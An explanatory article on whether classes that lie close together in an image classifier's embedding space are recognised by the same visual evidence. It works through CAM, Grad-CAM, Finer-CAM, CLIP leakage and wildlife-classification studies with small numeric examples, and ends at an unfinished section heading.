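# Does closeness in embedding space mean a vision model uses the same image features?

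## Embedding distance, attribution maps and what "the same features" can mean

An image-recognition network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, its embedding, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Pictures of one class tend to gather in one part of that space, so we can talk about the distance between two classes. People who work with these networks often take a short distance to mean that the network recognises both classes by the same visual evidence. Attribution maps, which are heat maps that score each region of a picture for its contribution to the network's output, can partly check this.

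In *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife*, Miao, Gaynor and colleagues (2019) measured distances between classes and also examined visual evidence. They trained a standard network, VGG-16, to tell apart 20 species in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. It classified 87.5% of the test images correctly, with accuracy ranging from 54.3% for reedbuck to 95.2% for civets.

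To compare the species, the researchers took 6,000 training images, 300 of each species, and recorded each image's embedding, the 4,096 numbers in the network's last layer before the output. They then arranged the species in a tree by hierarchical clustering, which joins the nearest points first and then the nearest groups. Distances in the tree represent distances between the species' average embeddings. Most of the antelopes grouped together, as did wildebeest and buffalo. Warthog, bushpig and porcupine also grouped together, although a porcupine is a rodent and the other two are pigs. The researchers describe one large cluster as animals with prominent tails or big ears, with baboons as an exception, and another as animals whose bodies are large relative to their appendages, with waterbuck as an exception. These descriptions are the researchers' interpretation, because clustering shows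 how close the groups are but not why.

In a separate analysis of features, heat maps on single photographs highlighted the nyala's white spots and stripes, baboons' faces and tails, and the black streaks on an impala's rear. The researchers then identified the units in the last convolutional layer whose responses were most informative about each species, and collected the image patches that activated those units most strongly. For the porcupine, the top-ranked unit responded to palm plants, which appeared in most of the training photographs of porcupines, and the second-ranked unit responded to quills. One of the top five units for reedbuck repeatedly responded to much the same stretch of background, because a single camera had taken many of the reedbuck pictures.

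The article's main text doesn't test whether species close together in the tree share more of these features than species far apart. The closest it comes is a discussion of errors. The network labelled 12% of reedbuck images as impala, 12% as bushbuck and 8% as oribi, all neighbours of the reedbuck in the tree, and Miao and colleagues partly attribute the errors to this closeness. But when they examined the misclassified photographs, they also found animals that were far away, over-exposed or half out of the frame. In one case, the network had correctly identified an impala in the foreground, but the photograph's label referred to reedbuck that were barely visible in the background.

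The researchers still inferred shared features from closeness. They ran photographs of ten species the network had not trained on through it and measured how far each species lay from the nearest of the 20 known species' averages. Samango monkey, aardvark and eland were no farther away than the known species were, and the article concludes that these three "appear to share features with the 20 known species". It suggests "monkeyness" for the samango and "antelopeness" for the eland, but no shared feature for the aardvark. *Deep learning applications in wildlife recognition* (Miao, 2022), the dissertation that includes the study, presents the tree as a view of how the model "perceived similarities and differences among species".

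That may well be right, but the palm plants are a reason to check. Porcupines and warthogs may sit together because of their body shape or because the cameras that caught them stood in similar vegetation, and the tree could look the same either way. The article also contains some evidence that trees and features can vary separately. A second network, ResNet-50, gave similar heat maps for baboon and impala but a somewhat different tree. The authors judged both similarities by eye, so this evidence is weak.

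### From a picture to a class score

Saying what would count as a check requires knowing where in the network the distances and heat maps come from. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes the simplest design to follow, which was built from VGG and other existing networks.

A picture first passes through a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. The record for one filter is a feature map, a grid that still has the layout of the picture. In the VGG version, the last of these layers produces 1,024 feature maps, each a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of cells (here 196). The network then averages each map over all its cells, a step called global average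 pooling:

$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The 1,024 averages $F_k$ are the embedding. Averaging throws the layout away: a wheel at the left edge and the same wheel at the right edge add the same amount to $F_k$. Finally the network computes a score for each class $c$ as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries,

$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k F_k$$

and a last function (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. The wildlife network differs in one respect. It has further layers between the feature maps and the output, so its embedding of 4,096 numbers is a more complicated function of the maps than an average.

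Either a class vector or a class centroid can represent a class in this space. The class vector $w^c$ is the list of weights the network uses to score an embedding for that class, and training sets it so that the correct class scores highest. In an ordinary classifier, it is a row of the final layer's weights. In CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, it is the embedding of a phrase such as the class's name, and the score is the similarity between the picture's embedding and the phrase's. The class centroid is just the average embedding of the class's images, which is what the leaves of the wildlife tree represent.

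There are also two usual ways to measure distance. Euclidean distance is the straight-line length between two points:

$$d_E(u,v) = \sqrt{\sum_k (u_k - v_k)^2}$$

Cosine distance ignores how long the vectors are and depends only on the angle between them:

$$d_{\cos}(u,v) = 1 - \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Euclidean distance and cosine distance can rank neighbours in opposite orders. For example, if $p=(3,4)$, $q=(6,8)$ and $r=(4,3)$, then $r$ is nearer to $p$ by Euclidean distance (about 1.4, against 5 for $q$). But $q$ is nearer by cosine distance (0, against 0.04 for $r$), because it lies in the same direction as $p$.

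The choice between class vectors and centroids matters at least as much. Suppose an embedding has only two entries, the amount of blue plumage and the amount of brown in the wing. One species of blue bird has its centroid at $(10,3)$ and another at $(10,1)$, and their class vectors are $(0,5)$ and $(1,0)$. The average bird of the first species scores 15 for its own class and 10 for the other, while the average bird of the second scores 10 for its own and 5 for the other, so the classifier gets both right. The centroids point in almost the same direction, with a cosine distance of 0.018, but the class vectors are at a right angle, with a cosine distance of 1. Whether the two classes are close therefore depends on which points are compared, and a claim that they are "close in embedding space" is incomplete unless it specifies the points and the distance measure. These numbers are deliberately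 extreme, and how well class vectors and centroids agree in a trained network is an empirical question.

### Attribution maps

In the pooled design, an attribution map falls out of the arithmetic. The class score is a sum over feature maps of an average over cells, and one can do the two sums in the other order. Zhou and colleagues call the result a class activation map, or CAM:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j)$$

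Each cell of the map holds its share of the class score, and the shares add up to the full score, apart from a constant bias term that was set to zero. Enlarged to the size of the picture, the map marks the regions that raised the score. It marked the head for hens and the plates for barbells.

An attribution map depends on both the picture and the class. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part, although the photograph's embedding was the same for both.

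CAM needs a network in which pooling comes directly before the class scores. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed that restriction by replacing the weights with gradients. Their weight for feature map $k$ measures how much the score $y^c$ of class $c$ would rise if the map's values rose a little, averaged over the cells:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

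In the pooled design each of those gradients equals $w^c_k/Z$, so $\alpha^c_k$ is the class weight up to a constant, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from a final ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Grad-CAM includes this step because it helps locate objects. Without ReLU, the localization error on the ImageNet photo collection rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But ReLU also removes from the map the regions that, on balance, counted against the class. The method is still in use, and *Hjort-YOLO* explains the detections of a recent wildlife detector with the same two formulas.

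Two other kinds of method don't need feature maps. Occlusion methods cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the class score falls. Gradient methods compute how much the class score would change with a small change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied them to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Researchers disagree about how faithful any of these maps is to the network.

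### Regions, features and circuits

Attribution maps and embedding distances are different kinds of evidence. Birchfield (2026) explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that people use a heat map to learn where in a single image a prediction comes from, and a plot of embeddings to learn whether the classes separate across many images. Comparing the two requires deciding what "the same features" means, and the phrase has at least three meanings.

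The weakest sense of "the same features" is that the network relies on the same regions of the image, such as the wing or the head. Attribution maps address this sense directly. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how little it can establish. The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala have much the same blue body but wings of different colours. On a photograph of the grosbeak, ordinary maps for the two classes are nearly identical. Suppose a classifier tells the birds apart by the wing. The wing is then the decisive region for both, and two maps that mark it would agree perfectly, even though the decisive feature is a different colour for each bird.

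In the second sense, a feature is a visual property that the network responds to wherever it appears, such as blue plumage or a wheel. Heat maps are poor at identifying these properties. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a Grad-CAM map easily finds the cat in an image but leaves it unclear why the network predicted "tiger cat". Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tried to address this in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their method passes the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Keeping only the share that flows through one chosen filter produces a separate heat map for that filter. Example images in which the filter mattered most then suggest what it responds to.

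One of their cases is a network that estimates age from faces. For three people, the heat map fell on the eyes, but different features contributed to each prediction. Large irises and round eyes contributed to the first (3 to 7 years), more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows to the second (25 to 32), and wrinkles, tear sacs and a large nose to the third (over 60). The same feature can also contribute in different regions. In a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, a filter for red spots contributed at both the head and a strip of red in the tail.

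Even a list of the features a network detects doesn't show how it uses them. Achtibat and colleagues examined four filters that respond to buttons or keys, whether the picture shows a laptop or a remote control. Two of them, for round buttons, raised the score for "remote control" and lowered it for "laptop". Another, for the layout of a keyboard, did nearly the reverse. The two classes look alike if one only counts active features, but nearly opposite if one also records whether each feature raises or lowers the class's score. "Uses the same features" therefore has to mean that the features push the two scores in the same direction.

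In the strictest sense, "the same features" means the same circuit, the set of internal components and connections that produces an output. *Zoom in* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) made circuits a research programme, based on the claim that networks contain meaningful features joined by interpretable connections. In one of its examples, a network recognises a car by combining features for wheels and windows. Two classes could depend on the same feature but use different circuits, because a network may have more than one way to detect that feature. Achtibat and colleagues traced a filter for "animal on branch" on a picture of a bee-eater and found that feathers, threads or fur, together with horizontal structures, had activated it. They add that different paths through the network can potentially activate the same filter. A shared component also does not guarantee a shared feature that a person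 would recognise. One filter in their study responded to the thin white lettering of watermarks on pictures of safes, whistles and mops, and also helped the network to recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads.

### What exactly is in question

Let $d(a,b)$ be the distance between classes $a$ and $b$, for a stated choice of points and distance measure. In all three versions of the question, the test is whether near pairs agree more than distant pairs do. Without that comparison, agreement can mean very little. For example, Achtibat and colleagues note that attribution maps for birds almost always fall on the head or upper body, whatever the bird.

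If features are image regions, we can test whether the attribution maps for $a$ and $b$ overlap more as $d(a,b)$ shrinks. We can compute both maps on the same picture, as with the dome and the palace, or compute the map for $a$ on pictures of $a$ and the map for $b$ on pictures of $b$. The second comparison needs a way to match parts, because two maps that each highlight a head won't overlap if the heads are in different corners of their photographs.

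To compare features, one would list the visual properties that raise or lower each class's score, and by how much, then check whether the lists agree more for classes that are close in embedding space than for distant ones. This comparison does not take into account where the properties appear in the image.

For circuits, the question is whether the same components and connections produce both scores. The natural test is to switch off those that the score for $a$ depends on and see whether the score for $b$ falls too. Achtibat and colleagues did the first half of this test for a single class. They switched off, one after another, the 20 filters most relevant to a watermark on a picture of a safe, and concluded that the watermark had helped the network but had not decided the classification.

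There are two main positions. The first is that closeness and shared evidence go together, so a map of distances also shows, roughly, which classes the network recognises by the same evidence. The second is that neighbouring classes may or may not rest on the same evidence, and only a separate examination can show which. The positions conflict only when both sides mean the same thing by "the same features". One can consistently accept the first about regions and the second about circuits.

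## The case that nearby classes are explained by the same regions

The main reason to expect neighbouring classes to share regions is that, in the pooled design, a class affects its own attribution map only through its class vector. Two classes with nearly equal class vectors must therefore have nearly equal maps on the same picture. This follows from the arithmetic alone, but it holds only for some kinds of closeness, and the guarantee is weaker than it first appears.

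### A limit on how far two maps can differ

Take one picture and one cell $p$ in the grid of feature maps. Write $A_p$ for the local feature, the list of values that the feature maps have at that cell. In this notation, the class activation map of Zhou and colleagues is the dot product $M_c(p) = w_c \cdot A_p$, the sum of the products of matching entries. On one picture, classes $a$ and $b$ share the local feature, and only their class vectors differ:

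$$M_a(p) - M_b(p) = (w_a - w_b)\cdot A_p$$

The size of a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Therefore

$$|M_a(p) - M_b(p)| \le \lVert w_a - w_b\rVert \, \lVert A_p\rVert$$

The first factor on the right is the Euclidean distance between the class vectors, and the second is the strength of the network's response at that cell. As the distance shrinks to zero, the two maps become identical everywhere.

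The Grad-CAM maps of Selvaraju and colleagues inherit this limit, because the final ReLU can't push two values further apart than they already were. The argument also works for networks with more layers between the feature maps and the output, as long as the last layer is linear. Write $h$ for the embedding, so that the class score is $y^c = w_c \cdot h$. Then

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \sum_m w^c_m \frac{\partial h_m}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

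The class again enters only through $w_c$, so before the ReLU the Grad-CAM map is $w_c \cdot G_p$, where $G_p$ depends on the picture and the cell but not on the class. The same inequality holds with $G_p$ in place of $A_p$. This applies to the VGG-16 network in the wildlife study and to CLIP, where the embedding of a phrase serves as $w_c$. The argument also applies to occlusion maps, because the drop in a linear score is the dot product of $w_c$ with the change in the embedding.

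The limit is informative only when it is small compared with the values in the maps. If both class vectors have length one and the angle between them is $\theta$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$, or about 0.45 at a cosine of 0.9. In *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024) compared CLIP embeddings of pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, with the text embeddings of their correct labels, and found cosines that peaked around 0.25. If local features match the text about as well as whole pictures do, a typical value in the map is about $0.25\,\lVert A_p\rVert$, and the limit falls below that only when the cosine between the two class vectors exceeds roughly 0.97. For any less similar pair, one map could be bright in a cell where the other is blank without violating the inequality. This is a worst case, because most local features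 won't line up with the difference between the two class vectors.

### The leakage lemma

A second version of the argument uses the angle between class vectors instead of the distance. On a photograph of a dog, the map for "cat" often highlights the dog. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) studied this known problem in CLIP, the similar model SigLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They attribute it to the text embeddings, which are never at right angles to one another.

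Their lemma takes two class vectors of length one and splits the second into a part along the first and a remainder:

$$w_b = \cos\theta\; w_a + r, \qquad r \cdot w_a = 0, \qquad \lVert r\rVert = \sin\theta$$

If the attribution method is linear in the class vector, the map splits the same way:

$$V_b(p) = \cos\theta\; V_a(p) + V_r(p)$$

Here $V_r$ is the map the method produces for the remainder. The researchers call the first term the ghost signal. In the dog photograph, the map for "cat" contains a scaled copy of the map for "dog", and the copy is stronger when the two phrases are closer in embedding space. The lemma also applies to pictures with several objects. For example, in a scene with a horse and a dog, the map for "sheep" is a weighted sum of the horse and dog maps, plus a remainder.

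The article's formula for Grad-CAM needs a correction. It defines the weights as the derivative of the score with respect to the text embedding. The score is the dot product of the text and image embeddings, so this derivative is the image embedding, which is the same for every class. As written, the formula would produce the same map for every class. The standard definition avoids this problem by differentiating the score with respect to the feature maps, and with it the lemma holds for the map before the final ReLU.

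The lemma is only approximate for other methods. Bilgiç and colleagues acknowledge that two methods designed for transformers, CheferCAM and AttentionCAM, use ReLUs and that DAAM, the method for Stable Diffusion, uses a softmax. They argue that any smooth function is roughly linear over small changes, and that their changes to the text embedding are small. It isn't obvious that they are small, because if two phrases have embeddings with a cosine of 0.59, the average they measured between ImageNet classes, removing the shared part from one embedding turns it by about 36 degrees.

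Even where the lemma holds, it proves less than its name suggests. The proof doesn't depend on the picture containing class $a$. On the same photograph of a dog, one can split the map for "cat" into a share of the map for "airplane" and a remainder in the same way. So the algebra can't be used to identify the dog as the source of the heat. The lemma also doesn't limit where the remainder's heat falls.

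Suppose the embedding has two entries, one for blue plumage and one for white in the wing. The class vectors are $w_a = (1, 0)$ and $w_b = (0.9, 0.436)$, both of length one, with a cosine of 0.9. Suppose the picture has two cells. The cell covering the bird's body has the local feature $(2, 0)$, and the cell covering its wing has $(0, 5)$.

The map for $a$ is 2 at the body and 0 at the wing, and the map for $b$ is 1.8 at the body and 2.18 at the wing. The ghost signal accounts for the $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ at the body, but the remainder adds 2.18 at the wing, so the two maps peak in different places. They still satisfy the limit from the previous section, which allows a difference of $0.447 \times 5 = 2.24$ at the wing, where the actual difference is 2.18.

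If the wing had no white in it, the second entry would be zero everywhere and the map for $b$ would be the map for $a$ scaled by 0.9. The cosine is the same in both cases.

The remainder can also cancel the ghost signal. If the second class vector is instead $(0.9, -0.436)$, white in the wing counts against class $b$. At a cell with the local feature $(2, 5)$, the map for $a$ is still 2, but the map for $b$ is $1.8 - 2.18 = -0.38$, which the ReLU sets to zero, even though the cosine between the two class vectors is still 0.9.

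### How much heat absent classes get

Bilgiç and colleagues found that the heat a map gives to an absent class grows with the cosine between text embeddings. This held for all five methods they tested, and the relation was statistically very clear but weak. The Pearson correlation was 0.18 for CheferCAM, 0.22 for LeGrad (which averages gradients over a transformer's layers), 0.23 for AttentionCAM, 0.29 for DAAM and 0.35 for Grad-CAM. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relation with cosine accounts for between 3% and 12% of the variation in heat.

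A loose relation doesn't refute the lemma, because the ghost signal also depends on the strength of the present class's map, which varies from picture to picture. But the correlations use the area under the heat map, which measures total heat and not its location. Two maps could have equal totals without sharing any heated cells, so this result is at best indirect support for the claim that close classes share regions.

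The same article does measure where the maps fall. Its remedy, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, removes from a class's text embedding whatever it shares with a list of related concepts, then draws the map from the rest. The researchers tested it on 4,276 ImageNet pictures in which people had outlined the object. For each picture, they drew one map for the class that was present and one for a randomly chosen absent class, then scored how well each map matched the outline, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

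Averaged over nine combinations of method and model, the maps for present classes scored 48.2 and those for absent classes 40.1. Removing the shared parts, using lists of concepts generated by the language model Gemini 3 Flash, raised the score for present classes to 51.6. The score for absent classes was 40.3, so those maps still covered the object about as well as before. With lists made from ImageNet's class names, the score for absent classes fell by about one point.

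The absent classes were chosen at random, so they were mostly not near neighbours of the present ones, yet their maps matched the outlines nearly as well. This makes it harder to attribute the overlap to closeness. Some of the match probably occurs because any map that highlights the middle of a photograph will tend to hit the object. In a scene with a giraffe and a zebra, even the map for "bird" lit up spuriously. To support the claim about closeness, the maps of near classes would have to agree more than those of randomly chosen classes, but these averages don't separate near pairs from distant ones.

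### Subtracting a similar class

The clearest case in favour comes from fine-grained recognition, where classes differ only in small details. Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on top of a frozen CLIP image network and computed the cosine between every pair of class vectors. The average cosine was low, but each class vector was very similar to a few others. The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala are one such pair, and their maps on a grosbeak photograph are nearly identical, as expected from such similar vectors. The blue body raises both scores, so these two close classes share both a region and a feature.

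The researchers regard this as a defect of the maps. A map that explains one class's score marks everything that raises the score, including what would raise a rival's score equally. Their method, Finer-CAM, explains a difference between scores instead. It replaces $y^c$ in the Grad-CAM formula with $y^c - \gamma y^d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Because differentiation is linear, the weights become

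$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \alpha^c_k - \gamma\,\alpha^d_k$$

In the pooled design, this means drawing the map for the vector $w_c - \gamma w_d$. On the grosbeak photograph, the highlight moves from the body to the wing. The method requires only the class vector for Grandala, not a photograph of one.

Finer-CAM is closely related to the leakage lemma. If the class vectors have length one and $\gamma$ equals the cosine between them, then $w_c - \gamma w_d$ is what remains of $w_c$ after removing its component along $w_d$. In the two-cell example, subtracting class $a$ from class $b$ with $\gamma = 0.9$ leaves 0 at the body and 2.18 at the wing. Zhang and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.6$ by default and average over the three most similar classes. They subtract before the ReLU, because subtracting one finished map from another gave noisy results.

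The shared part of two class vectors has no influence on the choice between the classes. Writing $F$ for the picture's embedding, the gap between the scores is

$$S_c - S_d = (w_c - w_d)\cdot F$$

A classifier chooses between the two birds by comparing their scores, so anything that adds equally to both doesn't affect the choice. The same regions can therefore explain each bird's score without explaining why the classifier chose one bird over the other. This is why a classifier can have near-identical maps for the two birds and still tell them apart. The one trained on Birds-525, a collection of 525 species, was 95.3% accurate.

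The regions that distinguish a class also depend on which class it is compared with. For one photograph of an Andean Siskin, a small yellow bird, the ordinary map highlighted the neck and chest, but the closest competing classes also have yellow on the body. The siskin's distinctive region was the wing when compared with the Patagonian Sierra Finch, the head when compared with the canary, and the back when compared with the bananaquit.

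To check that the new maps mark distinguishing regions, Zhang and colleagues hid the most highlighted pixels and recorded how the classifier's confidence changed. Write $p^c$ for its confidence in the correct class and $p^d$ for its confidence in the most similar class, with a star for the values after masking. The relative confidence drop is

$$RD = (p^c - p^c_\star) - (p^d - p^d_\star)$$

The table shows the drop after masking the top 5% of pixels, for classifiers built on CLIP and on DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. A large value means that masking lowered the correct class's score more than its closest rival's.

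| Dataset | CLIP, Grad-CAM | CLIP, Finer-CAM | DINOv2, Grad-CAM | DINOv2, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.041 | 0.049 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.151 |
| Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.222 | 0.243 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| FishVista (fish) | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.224 |

Finer-CAM does slightly better in every row. Zhang and colleagues also applied the subtraction to two other kinds of map and found similar gains, with one exception at this level of masking. With DINOv2 on Birds-525, subtraction lowered the relative drop from 0.042 to 0.036 for Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by its measured effect on the score.

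The size of the relative drop is hard to interpret because confidences have to add up to one across all classes. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class 0.90 and its rival 0.05, and masking hides only evidence that the two share. Both scores fall equally and other classes gain confidence, so the two confidences might halve, to 0.45 and 0.025. The relative drop is then $0.45 - 0.025 = 0.425$, a very large value, although the hidden pixels did not help distinguish the two classes. A higher value for Finer-CAM could therefore come partly from a larger fall in the correct class's confidence. That fall followed a similar trend to the relative drop as the researchers varied $\gamma$.

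Varying which rival class is subtracted gives stronger evidence. On Birds-525, subtracting the class that the network ranked second raised the relative drop from 0.174 to 0.198. Subtracting the third-ranked class gave 0.178, and subtracting the fourth-ranked gave 0.174, the same as no subtraction. This fits the idea that only close rivals share enough evidence for the subtraction to matter. The pattern is also expected because the measure compares the correct class with its closest rival, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the second-ranked class optimises the measure directly.

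### Which kinds of closeness count

All of this concerns class vectors, but Miao and colleagues built their tree of species from class centroids. How well class vectors and centroids agree depends on how the network was trained. Centroids have their own inequality, but it is less useful. If classes $a$ and $b$ have centroids $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, then in the pooled design the average score for any class $c$ is $w_c \cdot \mu_a$ on pictures of $a$ and $w_c \cdot \mu_b$ on pictures of $b$. The two averages therefore differ by at most $\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert \mu_a - \mu_b\rVert$. If the centroids are close, the map for $c$ has about the same total heat, on average, for pictures of either species. The inequality doesn't constrain where the heat falls, because pooling has already discarded the layout.

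The argument also applies only when both maps come from the same photograph. The local features are then the same for "impala" and "reedbuck", so they cancel out of the comparison. But when people say that a network recognises two animals by the same evidence, they usually have in mind the map for "impala" on an impala photograph and the map for "reedbuck" on a reedbuck photograph. The local features differ between those photographs, so even identical class vectors could highlight horns in one and dry grass in the other. The argument doesn't show that related classes share circuits either, though they may, because it starts from features that the network has already computed.

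Bilgiç and colleagues computed the cosine between text embeddings for all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The lowest was 0.10, the mean 0.59 and the median 0.61. The highest was 1.00, perhaps because ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine. If the embedding comes from the name alone, the two cranes get identical maps on every picture, no matter how much the evidence for them differs.

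The researchers take the mean cosine of 0.59 as a sign that leakage is nearly universal. But for an average pair, the unshared part of the class vector has length $\sqrt{1 - 0.59^2} = 0.81$, which is longer than the shared part, at 0.59. The two parts are equally long at a cosine of about 0.71. Even a short unshared part can be important. *LiteEmbed* (2026), a study of how to adapt CLIP to rare classes, reports that the direction in which CLIP's text embeddings vary most separates broad categories, such as cats from cars, while the direction with the fourth-greatest variation mainly separates close relatives, such as two breeds of cat.

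### A direction common to every class

The average of 0.59 may also say very little about pairs of classes. For any set of unit vectors, the average cosine over all pairs is almost exactly the squared length of the vectors' mean. With 1,000 classes and an average of 0.5925, the mean vector $m$ satisfies

$$\lVert m\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{1000} + \frac{999}{1000}\times 0.5925 \approx 0.593$$

So $m$ has length 0.77, and each class's text embedding is this shared vector plus a part specific to that class. Subtracting $m$ from every embedding lowers the average dot product between different classes to about zero. A pair with a cosine of 0.59 is therefore no more alike than two classes picked at random.

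Other studies of CLIP found the same pattern. Goodge and colleagues compared the ten CIFAR-10 labels with 1,850 ImageNet labels, most of them unrelated, and found average cosines around 0.75, three times as high as those between pictures and their correct labels. They put every label into the same sentence, "This is a photo of a …", which may account for some of this. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports a lower figure, about 0.3, both between ordinary captions and between pictures, and this fell to zero when the mean was subtracted. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) also found that the means of the text and image embeddings are both well away from the origin. *Hide and Seek* (2026) includes mean subtraction in its method. It treats the embedding of "an image of a dog" as a common text vector plus a part specific to dogs, estimates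 the common vector by averaging over many generic words, and subtracts it.

Attribution maps are linear in the class vector, so each class's map is the sum of a map for the common vector $m$ and a map for the class's own part. The map for $m$ is the same for all classes, near or distant. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* when they gave CLIP an empty string instead of a label. The resulting map closely resembled the stray hot spots in maps for real labels. They concluded that these spots come from features common to all categories, and removed them by subtracting an average over classes.

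The common part can't affect which class the network picks. Adding any vector $u$ to every class vector changes every score on a given picture by the same amount, $u \cdot F$, so the gaps between scores and the softmax probabilities stay the same. But it also adds the same extra map, $u \cdot A_p$, to every class's map. The table shows this for the two-cell example with $u = (10, 0)$.

| | Original | After adding $(10, 0)$ |
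|---|---|---|
| Class vectors of $a$ and $b$ | $(1, 0)$ and $(0.9, 0.436)$ | $(11, 0)$ and $(10.9, 0.436)$ |
| Cosine | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| Map for $a$ (body, wing) | 2, 0 | 22, 0 |
| Map for $b$ (body, wing) | 1.8, 2.18 | 21.8, 2.18 |
| Score of $b$ minus score of $a$ | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Both classifiers make identical predictions on every picture. In the first, the maps for $a$ and $b$ peak in different places, but in the second they both peak at the body and look almost the same. The cosine and the agreement between the maps both rise from the first classifier to the second, as the leakage lemma predicts, even though the network distinguishes between classes in the same way.

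This problem is worse for CLIP's text embeddings than for ordinary classifiers. Zhang and colleagues found a low average cosine between trained class vectors, so by the same algebra their common part is small once the vectors are scaled to equal length. A high cosine between the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala is therefore informative about that pair, unlike a cosine of 0.6 between two CLIP phrases.

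The common part may contribute to the correlations between cosine and heat. A phrase whose embedding is close to the common mean has a fairly high cosine with every other phrase, and its map also contains a larger share of the common map. Such phrases could produce a positive correlation without any leakage between particular pairs of classes. Repeating the analysis after subtracting the mean from every text embedding would show how much of the correlation remains.

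## The case that closeness leaves the features open

The limits derived so far hold when both maps come from one photograph. Two different photographs can have the same embedding for different reasons, because an embedding contains far fewer numbers than the picture it summarises. Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier, turns a picture of 154,587 numbers into an embedding of 4,096. For very small changes to the picture, the network behaves almost like a linear function. A linear function from 154,587 dimensions to 4,096 has at least 150,491 independent directions in which the input can change without affecting the output.

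A classifier should discard some differences between pictures, so that a dog gets much the same embedding in sun and in shade. But two small examples show that pictures can have the same embedding without sharing even a region or a feature.

### The same feature in different places

The first example relies on average pooling, which discards the layout of the picture. Suppose one feature map responds to wheels and has a grid of two by two cells. One picture has a wheel at the top left and another has the same wheel at the bottom right:

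$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The responses in both pictures average to 1, so the embeddings are identical. If a class gives this feature a weight of 2, both pictures score 2 for it. The class activation map for the first is 8 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and the map for the second is 8 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The highlighted cells don't overlap, and the correlation between the maps is −1/3. A third picture with a weak response of 1 in every cell would have the same embedding too.

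So the two maps mark the same feature in different regions. The example matters only if "region" means a place in the frame. If we first align the pictures by their parts, the maps agree because both mark the wheel.

In real networks, each cell's local feature also contains information from elsewhere in the picture. In convolutional networks, neighbouring cells draw on overlapping patches, and in transformers, self-attention spreads information across the whole grid. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied the final classification layer to each cell separately in five ImageNet classifiers. In the two that use self-attention, at least one background cell favoured the correct class in about 90% of pictures. Hiding the object reduced this to 36% for one network and 38% for the other, so much of the evidence in those background cells had come from the object. Moving a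 wheel in a real photograph therefore changes the features of several cells, and the embeddings before and after the move would probably be close but not identical.

### Different features with the same embedding

For the second example, suppose an early layer has one unit that detects stripes, with output $s$, and another that detects hooves, with output $k$. A later layer adds them:

$$h = s + k$$

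A striped deckchair gives $(s,k) = (1,0)$ and a brown horse gives $(0,1)$. Both have $h = 1$, but the deckchair's value comes entirely from stripes in the early layer, and the horse's comes entirely from hooves.

A real embedding has thousands of entries, and the two pictures would match exactly only if every entry gave stripes and hooves equal weight. They can still be close if some entries weight the two slightly differently. Suppose the embedding has a second entry, $0.1(s - k)$. The deckchair is then at $(1, 0.1)$ and the horse at $(1, -0.1)$. Their Euclidean distance is 0.2, compared with 1.41 in the early layer, and their cosine similarity is 0.98. A classifier could still separate them by putting a large weight on the second entry. Two classes can therefore be close in embedding space even when the network uses different features for each and can easily tell them apart.

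The later layer can fairly be described as having a single feature, "stripes or hooves", that both pictures contain, but this isn't what people usually mean when they say that a network recognises two things by the same evidence. In trained networks, it can be hard to tell whether a unit detects one feature or several. Achtibat and colleagues found a filter that responds to watermarks, whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. It could be detecting three features or just one, thin pale lines.

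These examples prove that closeness doesn't guarantee shared evidence. They don't show how often the two come apart in a trained network.

### Pictures altered to match another picture's embedding

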